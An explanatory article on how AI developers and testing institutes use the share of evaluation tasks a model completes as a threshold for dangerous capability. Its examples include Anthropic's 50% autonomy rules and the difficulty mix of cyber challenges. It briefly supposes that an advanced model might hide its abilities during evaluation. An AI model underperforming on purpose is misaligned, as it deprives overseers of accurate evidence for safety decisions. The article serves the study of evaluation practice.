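# The share of evaluation tasks an AI model completes as a measure of dangerous capability

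## What the task-completion rate is and why safety policies use it

The task-completion rate is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an evaluator judges an AI model to have completed. AI developers and government testing institutes use it to judge how close a model is to having an ability that could do serious harm, such as mounting cyberattacks, helping someone build a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without human help. The evaluator sets a threshold, for instance 50%, and treats a score below it as evidence that the model lacks the ability for now. A higher score leads to further tests or stronger protections.

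In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4 on 42 hard programming problems. The model solved an average of 16.6 problems over ten runs, so its task-completion rate was 16.6 / 42, or 39.5%. The 42 problems form a *task suite*, the fixed set of tasks over which the evaluator computes the rate. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below the 50% *score threshold*, which is 21 problems. A score threshold is a test result that the developer chooses to represent a worrying level of ability, or a point safely below that level.

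The task-completion rate differs from a *per-task success rate*, which is the share of a model's attempts at one task that succeed. Anthropic used a per-task success rate in the same round of tests, for the task of writing a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. The threshold was success in 20% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 32.6%. If p_i is the per-task success rate on task i, the expected task-completion rate on a suite of n tasks is the average, (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n. Models with very different per-task success rates can therefore have the same task-completion rate. A model can score 39.5% on 42 problems by always solving the same 16 or 17 and never the rest, or by solving each one about four times in ten. A user who keeps retrying would eventually get solutions to nearly all 42 problems from the second model, but to no more than 17 from the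 first.

### From a threat to a safeguard

The 50% line has consequences because a safety policy uses it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes frontier safety policies as protocols that leading AI companies adopt to keep the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of them set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers.

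Safety policies state most of their thresholds in words. By METR's reading, only xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark numbers. Someone therefore has to translate a description of what a model could help a person do into a percentage on a test, and every step of that translation rests on an assumption.

An evaluation starts with a *threat model*, an account of how a model could plausibly lead to catastrophic harm. The threat behind the 42 problems was that a model able to do much of AI research alone might speed up AI progress until the developer's ways of assessing and containing risk stopped working. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* how the threat model determines what to test. In their running example, a software developer attacks critical infrastructure from inside the organisation that runs it. The test can leave out general programming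 skill and reconnaissance from outside, because the insider already has the skill and knows the target. This approach assumes that the list of threats is complete enough. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) accept that a red team (testers who play the attacker) will always miss some routes to harm, and ask the developer to argue that its team is at least competitive with real attackers at finding them.

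The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat. For the 42 problems, the threshold was a checkpoint that Anthropic defined as the ability to do, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The assumption is that danger rises at about this level and not well before it. Anthropic wrote that there was no "bright line" at which the threat from autonomous models becomes concerning, so the checkpoint was partly just a convenient place to stop and have better security ready. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on a threshold while they design the test, because a dispute over what counts as crossing it does far more damage once there is a score.

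Evaluators usually can't test the harmful act itself, so they build *proxy tasks*, which are safe stand-ins for it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that survives on the internet by earning money; a proxy task is to open an account, unaided, on an online marketplace for small jobs. Evaluators must choose tasks so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the threat either. That assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, describes a model that fails at devising new biological threats, which experts regard as a bottleneck, but helps an attacker in a way nobody tested. Two models with complementary strengths could also get past a bottleneck that stops each of them alone.

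A model's result on a proxy task also depends on how well the evaluator runs the task. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out the model's best performance. It includes the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Clymer and colleagues regard training the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks as the strongest available check on hidden ability. This check can still miss an ability, because the model may have a different way of doing the task from the one demonstrated, and a sufficiently advanced model might hide what it can do.

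A score threshold assumes that a given success rate on the proxy tasks corresponds to the capability threshold, but the tasks don't determine what that rate should be. Gekker and colleagues write that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model. For their insider case, they set the threshold at a 10% success rate for a damaging attack, because the attacker may need only one success. For automated research, where the concern is a model that can do most of a job, requiring success on a majority of tasks makes more sense. Because the correspondence between score and capability is loose, developers often leave a *safety buffer*, a deliberate gap between the score threshold and the capability that causes concern. The buffer also has to allow for improvements made after the test. The Frontier Model Forum observes that users often find better prompts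 and tools soon after a release, so a capability out of reach at launch may come within reach months later.

The last step is using the score to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for models that had passed a capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model under ASL-2 if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and scores such as 16.6 out of 42 were part of the evidence for how far away it was. This step assumes that the stricter protections would be enough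 and would be ready in time, and that the model people use next year is still effectively the one that was tested.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A *rule-out evaluation* is a test on which evaluators take a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Most of the evaluations Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 were rule-out evaluations. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It sets a higher standard and typically needs a trial with human participants, which makes it much harder to run.

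Evaluations meant to rule out a dangerous capability work best with precursor tasks, which are easier than the capability itself. A person who cannot run five kilometres cannot run a marathon, but finishing five kilometres is little evidence that someone can. Similarly, a model that could handle a wide range of two-to-eight-hour engineering jobs should do well on problems that take somewhat more than one hour, so if it does badly on those, the evaluator can rule out the larger ability.

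A test score changes the probability that a model has a capability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability. On these easy tasks, a model with the capability would score below the threshold 5% of the time, and a model without it would do so 60% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 2%. After a high score, it rises to 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 37%, which is a reason to investigate further but well short of proof. The low score is reassuring only because a capable model would rarely get one. If poor elicitation caused a capable model to score below the threshold 40% of the time, the same low score would reduce the chance only from 20% to about 14%.

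Clymer and colleagues argue that developers can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability by having it perform an array of proxy tasks, while showing the absence of one is hard. But completing a task shows only that the model can do that task. Whether it also shows that the model could cause harm depends on how closely the task resembles the harmful activity, and precursor tasks, by design, don't resemble it closely.

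In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a particular actor's path to harm. He cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that scores on a written task can differ widely from success in the laboratory.

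Some tests therefore have two thresholds. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score under 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 capability and a score over 80% as ruling it in, with further evaluation for anything between. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic still judged it to be below the level of concern, citing expert red-teaming and early results from a trial with human participants.

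A rule-out evaluation also stops being useful when it reaches *saturation*, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. Anthropic declared the file-cleaning test saturated after the 15 successes in 46 attempts. An ordinary benchmark would still have plenty of room for higher scores at a success rate of one in three, but this test's only use was to show that the rate was under 20%.

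### Reasons for using a rate

The first reason safety policies use the task-completion rate is that it takes relatively little time and effort to measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish a set of mostly automated benchmarks within days. Studies that simulate a threat with human participants take so much effort that the Forum suggests running them periodically and not for every model. Developers don't repeat a trial like Anthropic's on bioweapons planning for every intermediate version of a model, because it needed groups of eight to ten people, each with up to two days to work, and outside experts to grade the results.

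A rate also lets readers compare models without expertise in software. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 15.4 on the 42 problems and Claude Opus 4 averaged 16.6, so the two are close. However, the reliability of a comparison depends on the testing conditions. On Anthropic's tests using a suite of AI research tasks, the two new models scored 0.355 and 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that part of the gap came from prompts and settings that its staff had tuned for the older model.

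Because a rate is a number, a developer can set a threshold before seeing the result. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers write down their scoring rules and planned analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to change the threshold after an inconvenient score. It adds that this is sometimes a mistake, since evaluators often discover a test's flaws only by running it. Anthropic has moved somewhat towards this second view. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, but says the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed them. Anthropic now recommends that the industry require a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of using AI Safety Levels. A task-completion rate can still be evidence in such an argument, but it no longer has a fixed role.

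A completion rate can also give early warning. A test of the full dangerous act shows no progress until a model passes it. The completion rate on a suite of tasks of graded difficulty rises before then, and developers can run the suite while a model is still in training. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given gain on a benchmark means for real-world ability, but an unusual jump from one model to the next is at least a reason to test more thoroughly and to tighten security in the meantime.

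An evaluator who wants to use the rate has a series of choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. Write the line: what share of what kind of task will stand for the capability threshold, and how large a safety buffer to leave.
2. Choose the tasks, and with them the mix of easy and hard ones.
3. Decide what counts as completing a task, whether partial progress earns anything, and how many attempts the model gets.
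4. Run the tests so that a failure reflects the model's limits and not a refusal or a clumsy scaffold, and a pass reflects skill and not a remembered answer.
5. Estimate how far the measured rate could be from the true one.
6. Set the result beside those of earlier models, either as a series of rates or as a time horizon, which expresses progress as the length of task a model can complete.
7. Combine the scores when several suites point in different directions.
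8. Decide what the result requires: ordinary safeguards, stricter ones, or more testing.

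## Writing a threshold as a share of tasks

Anthropic (2023) used a task-completion rate as a threshold in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The tasks were ones that a competent but not world-class expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. A model got ten tries at each task, with up to about $1,000 of computing per try, and passed the task if any try succeeded. A model that passed at least half of the tasks reached the threshold for ASL-3, the strictest safety level that Anthropic had defined by then.

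Self-replication is a model's ability to gather money and computing power, copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic set the ASL-3 threshold at early signs of this ability in a setting where nobody tries to stop the model. It didn't think a model at that level could escape on its own. Its main concern was that someone might steal the model and misuse it, and it saw a smaller risk that later improvements would let the stolen copy survive and spread.

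Anthropic published five tasks to go with the rule. Four were hostile: stealing access credentials, writing software that spreads by itself, planting hidden behaviour in an open language model, and breaking into a web service. The fifth, a programming job on a web framework, tested whether the model could navigate code written by someone else.

### The reasons for the numbers

Anthropic wanted precursor tasks that were simpler than real replication, and it used expert hours to specify how much simpler. It didn't explain why it chose a range of two to eight hours. The range was also provisional, because Anthropic still planned to test people on the tasks more carefully and to calibrate the difficulty with ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR.

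The ten tries are better justified. Anthropic expected that a model able to do a task one time in ten could be "easily improved" until it succeeded much more often. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, a paper on testing language-model agents that the policy cites, gives the same reasoning. Fine-tuning, better scaffolds and custom tools can each turn the same model into a more capable agent, so an assessment should consider the most powerful agent that anyone might build from it. Ten tries can still miss an ability, since a model that has a 10% chance of completing a task on each try will fail all ten about 35% of the time.

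Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 also accounted for later improvement by covering any model that could gain the ability through extra training and tools costing less than 1% of the original training. Some limit of this kind is necessary because there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to bring out an ability and training a model to have it, as Anthropic conceded eight months later in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

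The $1,000 cap on each try was roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours, or $125 an hour. On a two-hour task, the model could spend four times what the expert would cost. Testers could stop early if the model was clearly making no progress, and they were supposed to raise the budget to allow for known improvements that they had not yet built in. Ten tries at each of five tasks would cost at most about $50,000. The cap meant the rule tested whether a model could do the work for roughly what a person would cost, although a thief with more money could let the model run for longer.

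The 50% figure has the weakest justification. Anthropic called it "conservative" and wrote that it had chosen the figure to implement the safety buffer, but it didn't show how large a buffer this provided. With five tasks, a model can't score exactly 50%. Passing two tasks gives 40% and passing three gives 60%, so in practice the threshold was three tasks out of five.

### The compute buffer and the testing interval

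Anthropic defined the size of the safety buffer in computing power rather than tasks. Its unit was *effective compute*, roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken if training methods had never improved, so a better training method counts as extra compute. Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model became worrying, and it promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

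If a model becomes worrying at 60 units of effective compute, a sixfold buffer means the tests should trigger at 10. In the worst case, the developer tests a model at 9.9 units, just below the trigger, and carries on training. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, at about 40 units. That test triggers while the model is still a third short of 60, so training can continue for a while as the testers finish their work. With a threefold buffer, the tests would trigger at 20 units, and a model tested at 19.9 would not be tested again until about 80, well past the danger point. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests, and the gap between six and four was meant to give the testers time.

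Anthropic also promised tests every three months, to catch gains from better prompts and tools between training runs.

It is hard to convert a buffer in effective compute into a share of tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worrying model would pass every task in the suite, and that each doubling of effective compute raises the task-completion rate by 20 percentage points. Going from 50% to 100% then takes two and a half doublings, a factor of about 5.7, so a 50% threshold gives close to a sixfold buffer. If each doubling adds 30 points, the factor is only 3.2, and a model could go from below the threshold to the danger point between two tests. If each doubling adds 10 points, the factor is 32, and the developer stops far too early. Anthropic's policy did not say how completion rate rises with compute, and five tasks would hardly have been enough to estimate it.

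The policy allowed for the possibility that the threshold was in the wrong place. A score of 50% was meant to start an investigation, and Anthropic also had to pause training if the ASL-3 security measures were not ready. If it found that the buffer was larger than sixfold and that the model was not close to posing the risk, it would write new tests, amend the policy and continue training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them.

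### A definition or a warning sign

Anthropic described the threshold in two ways in the same document. In the main text, it wrote that a model shows early signs of self-replication ability "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in the appendix. Taken literally, this means that the five tasks define the capability and that a model that passes three of them is an ASL-3 model. In the appendix, Anthropic called the same tasks "examples" and "placeholders" that would almost certainly change substantially. It also described the evaluation as a warning sign that should trigger before a model reaches the level of concern.

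An "aggregate success rate" could mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks passed. Suppose a model tries each of five tasks ten times, succeeding once on each of three tasks and never on the other two. It has succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%. By the appendix's count, it has passed three of the five tasks, or 60%, which crosses the threshold. The appendix's count must be the intended one, since the main text refers to the appendix for the conditions of success.

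One reader asked Anthropic to reword the definition for a different reason. If a score on particular tests defines the ability, then a model that scores low because its testers elicited the ability badly lacks it by definition, even if better elicitation would reveal it. The reader wanted the company to define the ability separately and use the tests to detect it.

Anthropic first applied the rule in full to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The *Claude 3 Model Card* calls the 50% line a "warning indicator" and reports that the model stayed below it, failing at least three of the five tasks. With three failures, the completion rate could be at most 40%. Anthropic needed and published only this upper bound, so the testers could save effort. They replaced some tasks with strictly easier versions, reasoning that a model that failed the easier version would also fail the full one, and they sometimes stopped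 before ten tries when the model was making no progress. Claude 3 Opus passed an easier version of the credential-theft task and got part of the way through the task of tampering with a language model.

Anthropic called the line the "Autonomy Yellow Line" in a fuller evaluation report on the same model, published in May 2024. The model still had to pass half of five tasks, and one success in ten tries counted as a pass. Anthropic used *red line* for a capability that would be too risky under its current safeguards, and *yellow line* for a test score beyond which it could no longer rule out that the model had that capability. Its teams informally estimated a roughly 30% chance that the model would cross the autonomy yellow line after three more months of elicitation work, with no further pretraining.

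The new terms puzzled close readers of the policy. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, an outside commentary on the company's post, noted that the yellow-line tests sounded like those the policy had already attached to ASL-3. It suggested that the red line might now be the actual ASL-3 level, with the yellow line at least six times lower in effective compute.

An outside critic later accused Anthropic of demoting its own threshold without telling anyone. The critic read the 2023 policy to mean that passing half of the tasks was enough to make a model ASL-3, whereas the new report treated the same result as only a preliminary warning. The critic accepted that the original threshold might have been too low, but argued that Anthropic should then have raised it openly by amending the policy. Claude 3 Opus had not reached the threshold, so the critic was objecting to how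 Anthropic would have responded to a higher score, rather than alleging a breach.

A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which reviews the company's evaluations, replied that this was only a difference in terminology. The company often used "yellow line" internally for the test score that represents a threshold. That score has to be lower than the red line because it should trigger the next safety level as soon as testers can no longer rule out the dangerous capability. When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it acknowledged a separate ambiguity. It had swapped the placeholder tasks for others in its latest evaluations, and the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic maintained that the new tests were a stronger check of the 2–8 hour standard.

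Another outside commentator reread the policy and mostly agreed with Anthropic. On this reading, the red line was passing more than half of *all* tasks that fit the policy's description, and the five published tasks were a sample. The critic then withdrew the charge in a correction dated 15 October 2024, writing that the policy had been ambiguous and hadn't really committed Anthropic to what the critic had thought.

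This answered the accusation but left open whether the test was any good, and the commentator who had defended Anthropic's wording thought it might not be. If the five tasks are a fair sample, a score of 50% on them is an estimate of the red line and gives no early warning. A model that would pass 60% of all such tasks has about a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of the five and so looking safe. The yellow line is lower than the red one only if the five tasks are easier than the rest, or if counting one success in ten as a pass makes the test lenient enough. Either may be true, but the policy didn't show that either was.

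In its *Reflections*, Anthropic defended setting test thresholds in advance, arguing that clear commitments make it harder for commercial pressure to loosen standards. It accepted that this might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". A crude threshold can still restrain a company if everyone knows what the company has committed to do when a model reaches it. Here, careful readers agreed that the threshold was 50% but disagreed about whether a model that reached it was dangerous or only needed a closer look.

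### Half of the hard problems in SWE-bench

By 2025 Anthropic was using a different 50% threshold for autonomy, which applied to the 42 programming problems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real bug-fixing tasks from Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the original bug description and the relevant code and writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Anthropic selected the valid problems estimated to take more than an hour and used them as a proxy for the 2–8 hour tasks in its capability threshold.

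Both of Anthropic's 50% rules involve ten attempts, but they count them differently. A model that solves every problem in exactly one run out of ten scores 100% by the 2023 count and 10% by the 2025 count. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 problems. To meet the 2023 threshold, it would have needed to solve at least 21 different problems at least once each, and the average doesn't show whether it did.

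The later rule has a stricter standard for a pass but uses easier problems. A job that takes "more than one hour" may take 70 minutes, while the capability threshold starts at two hours. The easier problems make the rule trigger sooner, but averaging makes it trigger later. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as jobs lengthen from one hour to eight.

The average is also a poor match for the wording of the capability threshold. According to Anthropic, the threshold requires a model to "reliably complete a majority" of the tasks that would take an entry-level Anthropic engineer two to eight hours. A model that solves every problem in half of its runs scores 50% but solves none of them reliably. Another model might solve 22 of the 42 problems nine times in ten and never solve the other 20. It reliably completes a majority, yet its score is 0.9 × 22 / 42,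 or 47%, which is under the line. If the benchmark problems were as hard as the tasks in the threshold, a model could have the capability and still pass as safe. Any safety buffer has to come from the benchmark problems being easier than those tasks, and how much easier they are is unknown.

The hours are not quite comparable because they refer to different people's work. The 2023 policy used a domain expert's hours, and the 2025 threshold uses those of a junior engineer at one company. The benchmark's figures are estimates of how long the repair would take a software engineer. An engineer who already knows a project may finish a repair in an hour that would take a newcomer most of the day, so where a problem falls in the range depends partly on which engineer the estimator had in mind.

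The benchmark is also narrow. It contains only repairs to existing Python code with a known correct outcome, so it doesn't test planning a new system or deciding what to build. This matters little when the benchmark is used to rule out a capability, because a model that can handle a *wide range* of longer engineering jobs should also be able to repair bugs.

The source material is also public, and a model may have seen some of the fixes during training. In 2023 Anthropic said it would replace any task that turned out to be memorised, which is hard to do with a fixed public benchmark. But memorised answers raise the score, so they lead to false alarms. Automated tests that reject a correct fix are more worrying because they lower the score, which could hide a dangerous capability.

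The substitution is therefore reasonable when a model scores far below the 50% threshold, but less so as the score approaches it. Claude Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short of the 21 that make up half the set, a small margin when the size of the buffer is unknown. A threshold percentage is also meaningful only for the test it was set for. Anthropic's second test of the same 2–8 hour ability, the file-cleaning task, had a threshold of 20%, and the model had crossed it.

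### Other ways to write the line

Some of Anthropic's early thresholds combined a count with a human judgement. To reach the hacking threshold, Claude 3 Opus had to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of six classes of expert-level task. Security researchers also had to read the successful attempts and judge that they showed an expert's intuition about software weaknesses. The model scored 30% on one of the tasks. The experts were not concerned, because it had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that an attacker had already reached the difficult last step. A requirement like this prevents a model from reaching the threshold through luck or assistance. But it also means that the decisive judgement comes after everyone has seen the score, when a company has the most reason to explain away a bad result.

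For biology, Anthropic set its early-warning thresholds as improvements rather than fixed scores. One was a gain of more than 25% in accuracy when people below expert level answered dangerous questions with the model's help, compared with using Google alone. The other was a 25% gain over the earlier Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets. Anthropic deliberately set these thresholds low because experts had told it that strict pass marks were hard to defend. Crossing either one would trigger expert discussion and a review of transcripts. Comparison with an earlier model can miss gradual gains if the developer moves the baseline forward at each release. Four successive relative gains of 20% would then double the score without crossing a 25% threshold.

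A developer can also set the threshold on a weighted average. In 2025, Anthropic scored its suite of AI research tasks this way, giving partial credit and weighting each task by its quality and by how well it covered the skills that Anthropic's researchers need. The company committed beforehand to treating a score below 0.6 as ruling out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. It acknowledged that the boundary between weak and strong performance on such a suite is subjective. Weighting also lets a developer change the score by deciding which tasks matter most, and outsiders cannot easily check that choice.

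Numerical rules are rare outside Anthropic. A developer that wants to write one can start from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. The developer lists inexpensive benchmarks and sets a maximum score for each. If a model exceeds any one maximum, the developer has to test it more thoroughly and strengthen its protections. Anthropic's five-task rule, by contrast, allowed a model to do well on two tasks as long as it failed the other three. Acting on a single high score makes false alarms more likely as the list grows, but the immediate result of a false alarm is mostly additional testing.

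METR left the maximum scores blank and listed the scores of people and existing models beside them. Those scores show why a developer cannot use 50% for every test. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biology laboratory protocols, the average human expert scores 38.4% and OpenAI's o1 model scores 33%, so a model could outperform the experts without reaching a 50% threshold. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on similar material, human experts score 79% and the older GPT-4o scores 57.4%, so even a model weaker than GPT-4o could reach 50%. METR recommends setting limits well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models.

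The template also separates the two meanings that Anthropic's 2023 policy conflated. METR asks developers to publish *early warning thresholds*, scores low enough to give confidence that a model has not reached the dangerous capability, and *hazardous capability indicators*, the developer's best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. Publishing both lets readers see the buffer between them and argue about its size. A single figure of 50% could have been either one, and the dispute over the yellow line was largely about which one it was.

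None of these percentages today binds a leading developer in the form given here. METR's template is an example for others to adapt. Anthropic replaced its five-task rule with version 2.0 of the policy on 15 October 2024. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, leaves the choice of tests largely open.

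## Choosing the tasks: how mix and difficulty set the rate

After a developer has set a threshold such as 50%, the choice of tasks can still decide which side of it a model lands on. The same model will score high on a suite of mostly easy tasks and low on a suite of mostly hard ones. If the evaluator sorts the tasks into k difficulty bands, the task-completion rate R is

R = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + … + w_k × r_k

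where w_b is the share of the suite's tasks that fall in band b, and r_b is the share of that band's tasks that the model completes. The weights add up to 1. The model's ability affects only the rates r_b. The people who build the suite set the weights w_b, often without meaning to, by collecting more tasks of one kind than of another.

### The cyber challenges given to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show how large the effect can be. The company used challenges modelled on capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants attack a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. The results cover five categories: web applications, cryptography, vulnerable programs on a remote server, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) and networks of several machines. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at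 least once in 30 attempts.

Anthropic reported each category separately and published no total. Adding up its figures gives the following results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Share of all challenges | Solved by Claude Opus 4 | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29 | 50% | 23 (79%) | 21 (72%) |
| Medium | 15 | 26% | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
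| Hard | 14 | 24% | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |
| All | 58 | 100% | 31 (53%) | 25 (43%) |

For Claude Opus 4, the formula gives 0.50 × 79% + 0.26 × 33% + 0.24 × 21%, or 53%. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, but if it had set one at 50%, Claude Opus 4 would be over it and Claude Sonnet 4 under it. Other mixes of the same challenges give quite different results.

| Mix of challenges | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
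|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic ran them | 53% | 43% |
| Equal weight for each band | 45% | 33% |
| Without the easy challenges | 28% | 14% |
| Without the hard challenges | 64% | 52% |

Changing the mix of challenges shifts Claude Opus 4's completion rate by as much as 36 percentage points, while the two models differ by only 10 points on the full set. Without the hard challenges, even the weaker model completes over 50%. If Anthropic had collected just seven fewer easy challenges (22 instead of 29), and the stronger model had solved the same proportion of them, its overall rate would have been just under 50%.

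The categories also differ in difficulty. Web applications supply 11 of the 29 easy challenges, and cryptography supplies 9 of the 14 hard ones, so leaving out the hard challenges mostly means leaving out hard cryptography. Without any cryptography, Claude Opus 4 would score 23 out of 36, or 64%. With the five categories weighted equally, it would score 54%, almost the same as the original total, because its high rate on web applications would offset its low rate on cryptography.

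### Rating the difficulty of a task

Evaluators have several ways to decide which band a task belongs in, and each has its own errors.

The most direct way to measure a task's difficulty is to time people doing it. METR favoured this method in 2024 because time is relatively objective and lets an evaluator compare the cost of a model's work with the cost of a person's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses human times for its suite of short, self-contained cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It warned that the estimates could be too high or too low and that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. AISI has the least data on the longest tasks, which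 matter most for judging strong models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those.

Expert estimates are easier to get, and sometimes an evaluator has little else. AISI also describes its difficulty levels by the experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says apprentice-level work needs less than one year of experience. By July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the figure at roughly one to three years. Anyone comparing apprentice scores from the two publications would need to check that the label still covers the same tasks.

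For challenges taken from competitions, an evaluator can measure difficulty by the *first-solve time*, which is how long the fastest team took. Cybench, a public set of 40 such challenges, does this. Gekker and colleagues accept that the measure worked well for Cybench but doubt that it will always work for other challenges. Some cryptography challenges require a computer to try a huge number of possibilities. A team may see the solution at once and then wait hours for its program to finish, so an easy challenge can get a long first-solve time. Because it is the fastest team's time, it also depends on how many teams entered and how good they were, which makes it a poor estimate of how long one ordinary professional would need.

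Anthropic wanted an estimate for one person, and it sorted its challenges with SOLVE, a scoring system from the security company Irregular. SOLVE scores a challenge from 0 to 10 based on factors such as code complexity, the difficulty of finding the weakness and the expertise required. In Anthropic's version, easy challenges score below 4 and take less than an hour and a half, medium ones score from 4 to 6.9 and take up to four hours, and hard ones score from 7 to 8.9 and take much longer than four hours. Anthropic called these times "very rough". Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* likewise presents the system as a framework for judgement, not an objective score.

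SOLVE was also narrower than some of the tasks Anthropic used it to rate. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that the original version rated only finding weaknesses and developing ways to exploit them. Irregular later extended it to gathering intelligence, staying hidden, manipulating people and coordinating an attack in several phases. Anthropic had used the original version to rate its network challenges, where a model has to explore and move between machines, so those ratings may have missed part of what made the challenges difficult.

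Errors in the ratings affect a total that gives each band equal weight, but not the overall rate of 53%, where a solved task counts the same in any band. Suppose five of the easy challenges that Claude Opus 4 solved really belonged in the medium band. Its rate would then be 75% on easy challenges and 50% on medium ones, and its equal-weight total would rise from 45% to 49%.

All of these methods measure difficulty for people, which is only loosely related to difficulty for models. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. In reverse engineering, Claude Opus 4 solved the only hard challenge but neither of the two medium ones, and it failed two of the five easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally badly on medium and hard challenges overall. With so few tasks, chance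 could explain either pattern. There are known ways to make a task harder for a model without adding much real difficulty. Gekker and colleagues suggest misleading variable names as one, and warn that code style or irrelevant information can also change a model's success rate.

A difficulty rating also holds only if the model takes the route the designer had in mind. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration error let a model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had meant the models to start from a worse position, so the range was somewhat easier than designed.

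In 2024, METR proposed a check on the difficulty ratings. A model's success rate should fall as tasks get harder and approach 100% on the easiest. If it doesn't, an evaluator should look for a fault in the tasks or the testing before trusting the total.

### Covering the threat

A suite can have a sensible spread of difficulty and still test the wrong things. Gekker and colleagues give examples from a well-known student hacking competition that several groups had used to test models. Some of its challenges, such as finding a path through a maze or navigating an unusual data structure, require general computer science but little knowledge of security. Each such task makes the completion rate depend less on the dangerous skill. Suppose a model completes 8 of 20 security tasks, or 40%. Adding ten general programming tasks, all of which it completes, raises the rate to 60% (18 of 30), although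 the model is no more dangerous.

The mix can also give too little weight to the tasks that matter most. Anthropic considered network challenges the closest to real operations and used them as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but they make up only 4 of the 58 challenges. Claude Opus 4 solved two of them, including one that Anthropic considered a milestone for Claude models because the model had no special assistance. Each of those successes adds only as much to the total as solving an easy web challenge. The 58 challenges don't include Anthropic's most realistic tests, three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. The company reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on them than its predecessor.

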